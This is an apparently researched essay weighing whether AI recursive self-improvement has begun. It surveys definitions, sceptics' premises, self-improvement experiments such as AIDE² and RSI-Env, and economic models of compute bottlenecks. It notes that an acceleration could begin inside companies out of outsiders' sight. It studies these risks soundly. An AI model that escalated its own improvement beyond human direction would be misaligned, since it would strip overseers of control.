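# Is recursive self-improvement in AI still only theoretical? The sceptical case, the replies, and how far to trust developers' own evidence

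## What recursive self-improvement means and what sceptics deny

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) happens when AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help to make better ones still. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and for decades it remained speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build. In 2025 and 2026 language models became good enough at programming for their developers to hand over much of the work of building the next model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now treat RSI as a practical prospect. Sceptics reply that no such loop exists yet and that one is unlikely soon, partly because computing power is limited.

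Part of this dispute concerns facts and part concerns what the term means. Both parts need some background on how companies build these models.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights, which a computer adjusts step by step until the network's outputs fit the training data. People write the recipe for this process, which includes the network's design, the choice of data and the training code. Better AI comes from a better recipe, more chips to run it on, or both.

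The work starts with ideas, such as a new way to filter the training text. Researchers test each idea on small trial models, because most ideas fail and full-size tests would cost too much. The ideas that work go into one large training run, in which the model learns to predict text. Later training makes the model useful. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes one important kind of later training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests, and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers.

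AI now takes part at most of these points. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) divides the work into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). Favaro and Clark report that Claude writes most of the code the company adopts, reviews proposed changes for bugs, and carries out well-specified experiments at least as well as a skilled person. People still choose most of the problems, decide which results to trust, and judge when a line of work is a dead end. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks under human direction, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

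The argument over RSI depends on what computing power, or compute, is used for. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a finished model, such as the version of Claude a customer uses. Experimental compute goes into testing ideas, including through trial training runs. The research group Epoch AI estimated that about 90 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 was experimental, and 10 per cent went to final training runs. Inference compute runs existing models, such as a hundred copies of Claude hunting for bugs overnight. All three uses compete for the same chips, so a chip running an AI model that does research cannot test that model's ideas at the same time.

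Algorithmic efficiency is one of three measures that recur in the debate. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when a better algorithm gets the same result from half the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms reduced the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5 per year.

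Elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs held fixed. If one per cent more experimental compute yields half a per cent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. At that value, doubling experimental compute raises discoveries by only about 41 per cent, because 2 to the power 0.5 is about 1.41.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

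### Four claims under one name

Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reviewed 28 publications from 1965 to 2026 and found that most of the field's terms were never reused after being coined. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that caught on, and it has several meanings. In their joint paper, Cunningham and the other economists decided not to use it as a technical term, and their table of definitions separates four things instead.

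The weakest sense of the term is feedback, where a system's output is later used to improve or run that same system. Most technologies arguably have such a loop. Engineers use computers to design computer chips, for example. Two of the economists work at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, and their note on the paper lists people who call any feedback from AI to AI development RSI, including the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) uses the term in much the same way, for AI systems that "help train their successors". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an August 2026 essay on the mathematics of the subject, explicitly includes cases in which humans still do almost all the work, and cases in which the gains soon fade.

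Full automation of AI research is a much stronger claim. Favaro and Clark reserve "recursive self-improvement" for it, meaning a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to speak of research being automatable, meaning that AI can on its own make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company could have such a system and still employ people because of regulation or slow organisational change. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whom Cunningham quotes, distinguishes three successive levels of automation. At "adequacy", machines can just barely keep a field going by themselves. At "parity", losing the machines would slow the field more than losing all the people. At "supremacy", the field would speed up if the people left.

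Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in compute, human researchers or other outside inputs. That condition is demanding because a speed-up may come entirely from growth in those inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year more recently. To count as self-sustaining, a speed-up would have to continue with all inputs held constant, and whether the feedback is strong enough for that depends on elasticities. Acceleration driven by better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips, is usually called a software-only intelligence explosion.

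Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, uses a similarly strict definition of RSI in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. Lambert requires a closed loop in which models keep producing further models. Each model must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop must keep running without friction that wears the gains away.

An intelligence explosion, in the strict sense of the economists' table, means that AI capabilities become infinite in finite time. For example, capability could double in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. All the doublings would then fit within 24 months, however many there were. Under self-sustaining acceleration, the doublings might instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on. Progress would still get faster without end, but the total time would grow without limit,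 so capability would be finite on any given date.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the same contrast in equations. If A is capability and k a constant, then under dA/dt = kA^r capability reaches infinity at a definite date whenever r is greater than 1, and r = 2 gives the halving times above. Under dA/dt = A log A, capability eventually grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. The essay expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects real machines to follow the first equation indefinitely, since some limit would stop them. Many writers use "intelligence explosion" loosely, for any very fast and very large rise in capability.

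Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends on what the term means, as two statements from 2026 show. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement had been under way for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Favaro and Clark wrote of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." Thickstun knows that humans still direct the work, and Favaro and Clark report at length that Claude writes code for its successors. The two statements are compatible because Thickstun is talking about feedback from one generation to the next, while Favaro and Clark are talking about full automation.

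The same person may use both meanings. In a June 2026 newsletter, Clark distinguished a "maximalist" RSI, in which a system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies rises at a compounding rate. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term to Anthropic's report that AI was helping to speed up AI research, which is only feedback.

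### From Good to Yudkowsky

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) records that I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1959 and set it out more fully in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The argument relies on this process repeating, which Good left implicit, with each machine designing a better designer than itself.

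Later writers have re-examined the word "unquestionably". A better designer gets further only if its ability has grown more than the difficulty of the next design problem. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit and called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even full automation of AI research need not lead to an explosion if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop.

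Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and plausibly coined it, in a 2001 text. Unlike Good, Yudkowsky pictured a machine that worked on itself. This "seed AI" would understand and rewrite its own design, and the real gains would begin only once it had reached a considerable level of general intelligence. By 2013 Yudkowsky was framing the question in economic terms, as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much more thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to build better minds.

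Present practice looks more like an ordinary research department with AI doing some of the work than like a seed AI. Claude works on the code, data and experiments for a separate, later model, rather than rewriting its own weights at will. The loop runs through a company with a budget, a limited number of chips and human managers, and sceptics expect these constraints to weaken it.

### The sceptical argument

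Sceptics differ in emphasis, but their case comes down to five premises.

1. No one has demonstrated a self-improving loop. The loop in question is full automation, a system that builds a better successor without people, which then does the same again. The premise does not deny feedback. Lambert grants that models already take part in improving models, and Thickstun calls the practice years old. Thickstun's point is that when researchers have tried to get models to train and improve new systems by themselves, the result has been minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

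2. Research needs compute, and compute cannot grow as fast as AI labour. Once AI can do a researcher's job, a company can add researchers by starting more copies. The copies need inference compute, and their ideas need experimental compute for trial runs. Chips come out of factories and draw on power stations, neither of which anyone can copy. Some better algorithms may also pay off only in larger training runs, so that training compute becomes a limit as well. The target of this premise is self-sustaining acceleration, above all the software-only kind, and it applies even if AI does all of the research.

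3. Each advance is harder to find than the last. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever-growing research effort. Lambert expects the same of AI and borrows a phrase from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the "complexity brake": the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. If difficulty rises faster than the AI researchers improve, every turn of the loop adds less than the one before. This premise too is aimed at self-sustaining acceleration, and so also at an intelligence explosion.

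4. AI is weak at open-ended research. Present systems do well when someone gives them a number to improve, such as a model's error on a test. Interconnects carries Lambert's argument that the best researchers do something else: they weigh many measures at once and make many ideas work together. Salvaggio, a writer on technology, traces the recent gains to training on problems that a program can mark, and sees no reason to infer equal gains where no program can. The premise bears on full automation. Anthropic concedes a version of it, since Favaro and Clark report large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

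5. Developers' contrary claims are self-interested, and outsiders cannot check them. Salvaggio wrote in the week in November 2026 when Anthropic was due to list its shares, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and noted that the company had redacted the evidence METR found most useful in an assessment of its research speed. This premise is about testimony. It addresses the claim that feedback is already speeding up research by a large factor, and through that claim the forecasts of automation and acceleration that people build on it.

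Sceptics conclude from these premises that a self-sustaining loop is unlikely soon. They can reject one premise without rejecting the others. Someone who rejects the fourth, and accepts that AI will soon do open-ended research well, can still hold that scarce compute or harder problems would stop the acceleration. A sceptic who thinks compute is no obstacle can still doubt that AI will ever choose good research questions.

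Lambert still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, but thinks that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

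## Has a self-improving loop ever been demonstrated?

The sceptics' first premise is that no AI system has yet built a better successor that then built a better one itself, all without human help. AI agents have sped up the training of other models, rewritten their own code and, in a few experiments from 2026, retrained the model they run on. None of this meets the full definition of recursive self-improvement, but some of it comes closer than the premise suggests.

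### What a demonstration would have to show

Lambert's definition in Interconnects has three conditions: a closed loop, gains that grow from one model to the next, and no friction that wears them away. Experimenters can test each one. The loop is closed if the system produced by one round carries out the next, and no person picks the changes or repairs the machinery along the way. The gains grow if the new system is better at making improvements than the one it replaced. Friction is not wearing the gains away if this stays true for several rounds with the same resources per round.

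Feedback is the hardest of these to establish. An unchanging AI system can keep raising another system's score, just as a mechanic can keep making a car faster without becoming a better mechanic. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, therefore ask for a "swap test". The experimenter gives the improving system the same starting program and budget before and after an upgrade, and compares what the two versions produce. If the later version's product is better, the upgrade made it a better improver. To demonstrate compounding, the experimenter would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that the advantage keeps growing.

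### AI that speeds up the training of other models

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite it as a case of AI speeding up AI research, because its discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1 per cent. Google's engineers chose the problem and wrote the test. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the saving amounts to only about four days of normal progress. It also did little to close a loop, because cutting a Gemini model's training time by 1 per cent does not make the model better at proposing changes to programs, unless Google uses the saved time to improve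 that ability.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives agents a harder target because people have already worked on it for years. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds. Developers have since used one idea from the contest, a rule for adjusting weights called Muon, to train large models such as Kimi K2, so improvements found at this small scale can also help train larger models.

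The contest also lets us compare the cost-effectiveness of agents and people. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which spending the same money on human labour would have produced the same speed-up. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. By July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with up to $10,000 to spend on chips and model use, had made the March recipe about 1.5 per cent faster. Human labour costs very roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent, which puts the agent's horizon at about $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought about 60 per cent of the speed-up was worth adopting, and much of the rest depended on tricks that worked only for this target.

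Newer models do better on a variant of the contest focused on the rule for adjusting weights. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7 per cent of the gap to the human record in almost nine days. Opus 4.8 closed 39.4 per cent in three days, and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1 per cent in about one, so some of Fable 5's lead may come from its longer run.

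The biggest recent improvement in the main contest still came from a person. In October 2026, Brunborg cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints based on short sequences of words (*N-gram hinted language modeling*, 2026). By Brunborg's count, that was a larger gain than all earlier improvements since 2025 combined.

People had already set the goal for the NanoGPT agents and the measure of their progress. The agents learned to train a small model faster, but that model took no part in the next round of research, so this was not a closed loop.

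### Programs that rewrite their own scaffold

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called a scaffold or harness, controls what the model reads, which tools it can use and what happens to its output. Since a scaffold is ordinary code, a model that programs well can rewrite it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out the extreme version of this idea in theory long before language models could program. His Gödel machine may change any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that such proofs are generally impractical, so later systems instead run the changed program and keep it if it scores higher.

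STOP, an early self-improving system, is a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, and its designers then applied it to itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes how its successors could change more of the agent. Gödel Agent and SICA rewrite their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of many variants, so a variant with a middling score can still lead to a strong one. The underlying model stays the same, which limits how far such a loop can go. The choice of model also affects whether the loop works at all. According to Chen and colleagues, STOP's rewritten version was a better improver than the original when both ran on GPT-4, but not when they ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

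The most thorough experiment with scaffolds is AIDE², which Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built at the start-up Weco AI. An inner agent works on research tasks, such as training a model to a target, within a fixed budget. An outer agent reads the inner agent's code and results and proposes a rewrite, which is kept only if the inner agent then scores higher on data it has never seen. In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and seven were kept. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final inner agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that had not been used to select the rewrites.

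Throughout that run, however, the outer agent was the engineers' own program, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The inner agent was being improved but did not do the improving. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They put an improved inner agent in the outer role and compared it with the engineers' agent, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The improved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the other after about 40, but the runs varied so much that they call the result inconclusive. More runs would have cost too much.

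### Systems that retrain themselves

In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) let a system change its own weights as well as its scaffold. They started from Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small Chinese model, and gave it ten rounds of three hours each. In each round the system could write training data, choose a training method, run the training and edit its scaffold. Any new version that ran properly took over the next round, whether or not it was better. In most runs the researchers set a goal, such as better factual knowledge, and in one the system chose its own direction. A separate program, which the system could not edit, measured the results.

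In the run on factual knowledge, the score on a set of short factual questions rose from 82 to 85 per cent and then to 88 as new versions took over. This appears to be the closest public case to a system training its own successor, which then continues the work. But the chain was short. The final version contained one change to the scaffold and one to the weights, and the successor was the original model with some extra training. No one has published a case of an AI system doing all the work of building a model better than itself from scratch.

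Alongside this gain, the system's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 65.2 to 53 per cent, and its score on command-line tasks fell from 12.4 to 5.6. Two equal steps of three points are also not evidence that the later version was better at making improvements than the first.

*递归自我改进* (2026), an overview on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, describes a longer chain of improvements. In an experiment called Self-Rewriting, a model of the same size edited its own weights and improved for eight rounds in a row, ending 6.6 percentage points higher on unseen mathematics problems. Smaller models either gained nothing or got worse.

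| System | What changed | Who set the goal | What checked the result | Did the improved system make the next improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Code used in training | Google's engineers | Automatic tests | No |
| NanoGPT agents | Training recipe for a small model | The contest's rules | Timed training runs | No |
| STOP | Its own scaffold | Researchers | Scores on set tasks | Yes, with the model unchanged |
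| AIDE² | A research agent's scaffold | Weco's researchers | Hidden test data | Only in the ignition test |
| RSI-Env | Scaffold and weights | Researchers, or the system itself in one run | A separate program | Yes, over a short chain |

### Evidence that improvers get better

Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, most of them from 2026. Of the 90 that apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to their own system, 26 claim that the improvement procedure itself got better. Only four of those 26 ran a swap test with equal starting points and budgets. Three found the later improver better, and in the fourth, STOP, the result depended on the model.

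MetaRSI is the clearest positive case. Its designers made two copies of the same system and let the original improver work on one and the updated improver on the other. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2. A system called MASS also produced a positive result, but it is weaker because AI judges scored the gains and the system made no progress on two benchmarks that a program could mark.

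Gains have therefore fed back into the improver at least once under controlled conditions, so a blanket denial is too strong. But the gains have not clearly continued at the same pace. In ECG-RSI, one of the studies in the audit, gains on outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points to 3.01 and then to 0.38 over three rounds. The DataFoundry system did best after two rounds, and a further round cut its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3. The loop is often not fully closed, either. In one robotics experiment, people made about two repairs to the scaffold for every change the loop accepted.

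Most of this evidence is weak, whether it suggests progress or failure. Of the 90 studies, 73 per cent report a single run of the loop or don't say how many they ran, so their results may be due to chance. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey from September, also finds the evidence limited. It concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making further ones, but that no study has established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

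### Lambert's frictions and the replies

Lambert expects only "lossy self-improvement", because friction weakens every condition for recursive self-improvement. The loop will not fully close, because people at the top decide who gets chips and which projects to back. A company is unlikely to give models billions of dollars' worth of compute to experiment with on their own.

Feedback is weaker because a leading model needs many abilities at once rather than one high score. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty of later training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, which developers have to gain without harming the model's other abilities. In the RSI-Env run on factual knowledge, for example, performance in science collapsed.

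The pace drops because each extra agent adds less. Copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas, and a researcher who gains a lot from directing three or four agents could hardly think up 300 tasks a day for them. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share p of the work becomes n times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/n) times faster. With p at 90 per cent, 10,000 agents make the whole slightly less than ten times faster.

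*Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day project in which agents did research on later training. The agents spent 3.6 per cent of their session time reasoning and 87 per cent waiting for experiments and other jobs to finish. Even instant reasoning would have saved almost no time, although agents with better ideas might have needed fewer experiments.

A reader of Lambert's essay replied that better models will write better training data, especially in mathematics and code, and that this will outweigh the growing complexity of the work. That is plausible where a program can check the answers, but it does not address Lambert's point about improving many abilities at once.

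A more general reply is that p need not stay at 90 per cent. If AI takes over most of the remaining work and p rises to 99 per cent, the ceiling rises from ten times to a hundred. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement about this at a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Some participants expected each round of automation to speed up the next, so that early bottlenecks would soon disappear. Others thought that the tasks AI takes over first are unusually easy to describe and mark, and that success on them is little evidence of success on the rest. Progress may also keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

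Lambert's conditions are also stricter than the practical concern requires. Progress would still accelerate if improvements stayed the same size but arrived at ever shorter intervals. A loop can also achieve a lot before it fades. In AIDE², seven accepted changes in eight days matched or beat two years of engineering, though the engineers' own agent was in charge.

### From "never demonstrated" to "unlikely soon"

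On the strict meaning of RSI, then, the sceptics are right that no self-improving loop has been demonstrated. That doesn't settle whether their conclusion follows, because every new technology lacks a precedent until it first works. The lack of a demonstration is evidence against a loop being near only to the extent that, if one were near, we would already have seen it.

The absence of a public demonstration is strong evidence against a full loop being close only if a close loop would probably have produced one by now. Suppose someone gives even odds that a full loop is only a few years away, and assumes that no demonstration would exist yet if it were further off. If a loop that close would have had a 90 per cent chance of producing a public demonstration by now, the absence of one should lower the estimate from 50 to 9 per cent. If the chance was only 20 per cent, the estimate should fall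 only to 44 per cent.

The best sceptical argument is that if strong feedback were easy to get, some of the loops already tried should have shown gains that grow round after round. Scaffold loops cost little compared with frontier training, and researchers have tried many of them. Chen and colleagues found 173 papers that use the term RSI or a close variant in their title or abstract, 106 of them posted between 1 September and 17 October 2026. But the ignition test ended in a tie, and several loops slowed down or went into reverse. Lambert cites "AutoML", the automatic search for better model designs, as a precedent. Between 2017 and 2022 many researchers expected it to transform their work, but it never changed Lambert's own job. Developers also have good commercial reasons to announce a working loop, yet Anthropic's staff write that they do not have one.

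The strongest counterargument is that a self-improving loop could be near and easily have gone unnoticed. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into levels, from engineering up to setting the direction of a whole programme. Full automation requires the top levels, and they warn that little evidence about those may appear until shortly before it happens. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so an acceleration could begin where outsiders cannot see it. STOP's loop worked with GPT-4 and failed with weaker models, which suggests that a loop may need a model above some threshold of ability. If so, failures below that threshold are weak evidence about what later models will do.

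Cost and time also make it less likely that anyone has already demonstrated such a loop. Weco's researchers could not afford enough runs to settle their test, even with small tasks and unchanged models. A developer needs months to train and test a frontier model, so showing that the pace holds over several generations could take more than a year, even if the loop worked from the start.

The small experiments are evidence against the idea that compounding comes easily once a program can edit itself. They are weaker evidence against a loop that trains new frontier models, because a scaffold around an unchanged model soon reaches its limits, whereas a new model can be more capable overall. Even if such a loop were coming soon, it is hard to put the chance of an earlier public demonstration above one half. At one half, the lack of a demonstration would lower the probability of a loop soon from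 one in two to one in three. That is a reason for some doubt, but the claim that a loop is unlikely soon also depends on the sceptics' other premises, which give reasons why it would stall.

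## Does limited computing power stop the loop?

The sceptics' second premise is that a company could copy its AI researchers but not the chips they need, so self-sustaining acceleration is unlikely even if AI does all the research. A shortage of chips could slow the company when it trains a new model, tests ideas, or runs the AI researchers.

### What developers use their chips for

Full-size training runs are the slowest step. A developer needs months to train and test a frontier model, and researchers who think a hundred times faster cannot speed up chips already running at full speed. If each generation needed a new three-month run, a developer could train at most four successive generations in a year. Better algorithms only partly remove this limit. After a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a company could reproduce a model that once took three months to train in about nine days,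 but a more capable model would need a bigger run, which would use up some of the gain.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on final training runs, the ones that produced the released versions of its models. The $500 million excludes the "derisking runs" that engineers do in preparation. The rest of the money went on trial runs, basic research, generating artificial training data and other work. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that other AI companies also use most of their research compute for experiments.

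The premise is therefore strongest for experiments. Researchers usually cannot work out on paper whether a new training method will succeed, so they have to try it. With ten times as many researchers and the same chips, each researcher would have a tenth as much compute for trials. Still, a large budget for trials does not prove that research would stall without a larger one. OpenAI may have spent billions on trials because it had no alternative, or because compute cost less than the extra thought that would have made many of them unnecessary.

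Running AI researchers takes chips too, though perhaps not very many. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanied a 2025 scenario of rapid automation, projects that a leading company would use only 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 per cent for their experiments. These figures are guesses, but better software would ease the limit, because a company that halves the compute each AI researcher needs can run twice as many on the same chips.

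### How fast the supply of chips grows

The supply of chips is growing fast, though more slowly than the number of AI researchers could. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. Its more recent figures suggest that growth will slow. The computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If these additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually fall to the same rate.

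Epoch AI also saw signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Some suppliers are still speeding up. The computing power of the Google TPU chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI. The world's stock of AI chips was recently equivalent to around 20 million H100s.

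One company's compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the company takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In principle, OpenAI could get seven to ten times as much without anyone making another chip, if it could outbid everyone else.

Money would run out first. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If it tripled that sum every year, it would spend $1.35 trillion in 2029. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute. They also model a loop in which more capable AI raises economic output and the extra income pays for more chips. That loop, which a software-only intelligence explosion would lack, could sustain an acceleration for longer,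 but it could run no faster than people can build chip factories and power stations.

### A model of research with two inputs

Whether a fixed stock of chips would stop an acceleration depends on how well researchers can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu put this question into a standard economic model. Research effort F comes from research compute K and labour L, which may be human or AI:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

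The weight γ, between 0 and 1, represents the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio, like taxis and drivers. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ).

The table shows how many times research effort grows at different values of σ when labour increases and compute stays the same. The two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1.

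| Growth in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

At σ = 0.5, effort can at most double, however many AI researchers the company adds. The results for the lowest and highest σ differ by a factor of only 2.4 with ten times the labour, but by a factor of 133 with a thousand times. So a shortage of compute might be hard to notice early in an acceleration and still end it later. The ceiling also depends on γ, the weight on compute. At σ = 0.5 it equals 1/γ, so lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the ceiling from 2 to 5.

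Whitfill and Wu then connect effort to progress. The quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ

Here θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, constant effort brings smaller and smaller percentage gains, because ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the company run more copies on its existing inference chips. Labour L therefore grows with A, and more labour then raises A further.

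With all chips fixed, algorithms improve explosively under these conditions:

- if σ is below 1, only when φ > 1
- if σ equals 1, only when φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1
- if σ is above 1, only when φ + λ > 1

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, extra labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling, so the acceleration would continue only if ideas became easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since a human research team of constant size could then produce an explosion without any AI. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can eventually replace compute and there is no ceiling.

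Some invented values show how much the outcome depends on σ. Suppose φ is 0.4, λ is 0.8 and γ is 0.5. At σ = 2, the relevant sum is 1.2 and the loop explodes. At σ = 1, the sum is 0.8 and the loop fades. At σ = 0.5, only φ counts, so the sum is 0.4 and the loop falls further short of exploding. Even with a high σ, the loop can fade if ideas get harder to find too quickly.

### Two estimates from the same data

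Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If a company keeps its costs down, its compute per employee should rise by σ per cent when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute.

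But researchers may specifically need trial runs close in size to the largest models, and these use more chips as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated their analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run as the input, and estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

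The two results come from the same behaviour. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute rather than staff. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and a company that spends a larger share of its budget on something that has become cheaper is probably using it to replace something else. A near-frontier experiment, however, became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell. Companies that gave such experiments a larger share of their budgets despite the rising expense probably could not do without them.

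The data are too weak to settle which version is right. The staff figures do not separate researchers from salespeople, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and sites such as Glassdoor. The roughest assumption is that research compute equals one third of training compute for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu took that ratio from a news report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI says that the report's division between "compute to train models" and research compute is unclear, and its own breakdown is very different, with final runs taking only a tenth of the total.

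A wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if it were equally wrong everywhere. But if the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be off, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one based on near-frontier experiments "could be badly wrong". Fixing research compute at a third of training compute also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. All the variation in experiments per employee then comes from the number of employees, which is weak evidence of how companies respond when experiments become more expensive.

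The estimate of 2.58 also has problems. It drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the 0.89 result as qualitatively similar, but at values below 1, an explosion requires φ to exceed 1. The result is also only about one standard error from 1, so the data cannot establish whether the true value is above or below 1. Adjusting for the size of training runs also changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input.

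The low estimate holds up in more of the checks, which is a slight reason to think that compute matters a great deal. But the estimates do not show that an acceleration would soon stop, because with equal weights even σ = 0.89 would cap research effort at more than 300 times its present level. Whitfill and Wu plan to measure σ with randomised trials, which would be better evidence than company accounts.

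### Doing more research with the same chips

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines the economic version of the sceptics' argument. Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed out that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, and argued that a similar value in AI would end a software-only explosion early. Davidson calculates that at such a value, with the two inputs weighted equally, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now. Estimates of σ from across the economy give ceilings between 2 and 100 times the current pace.

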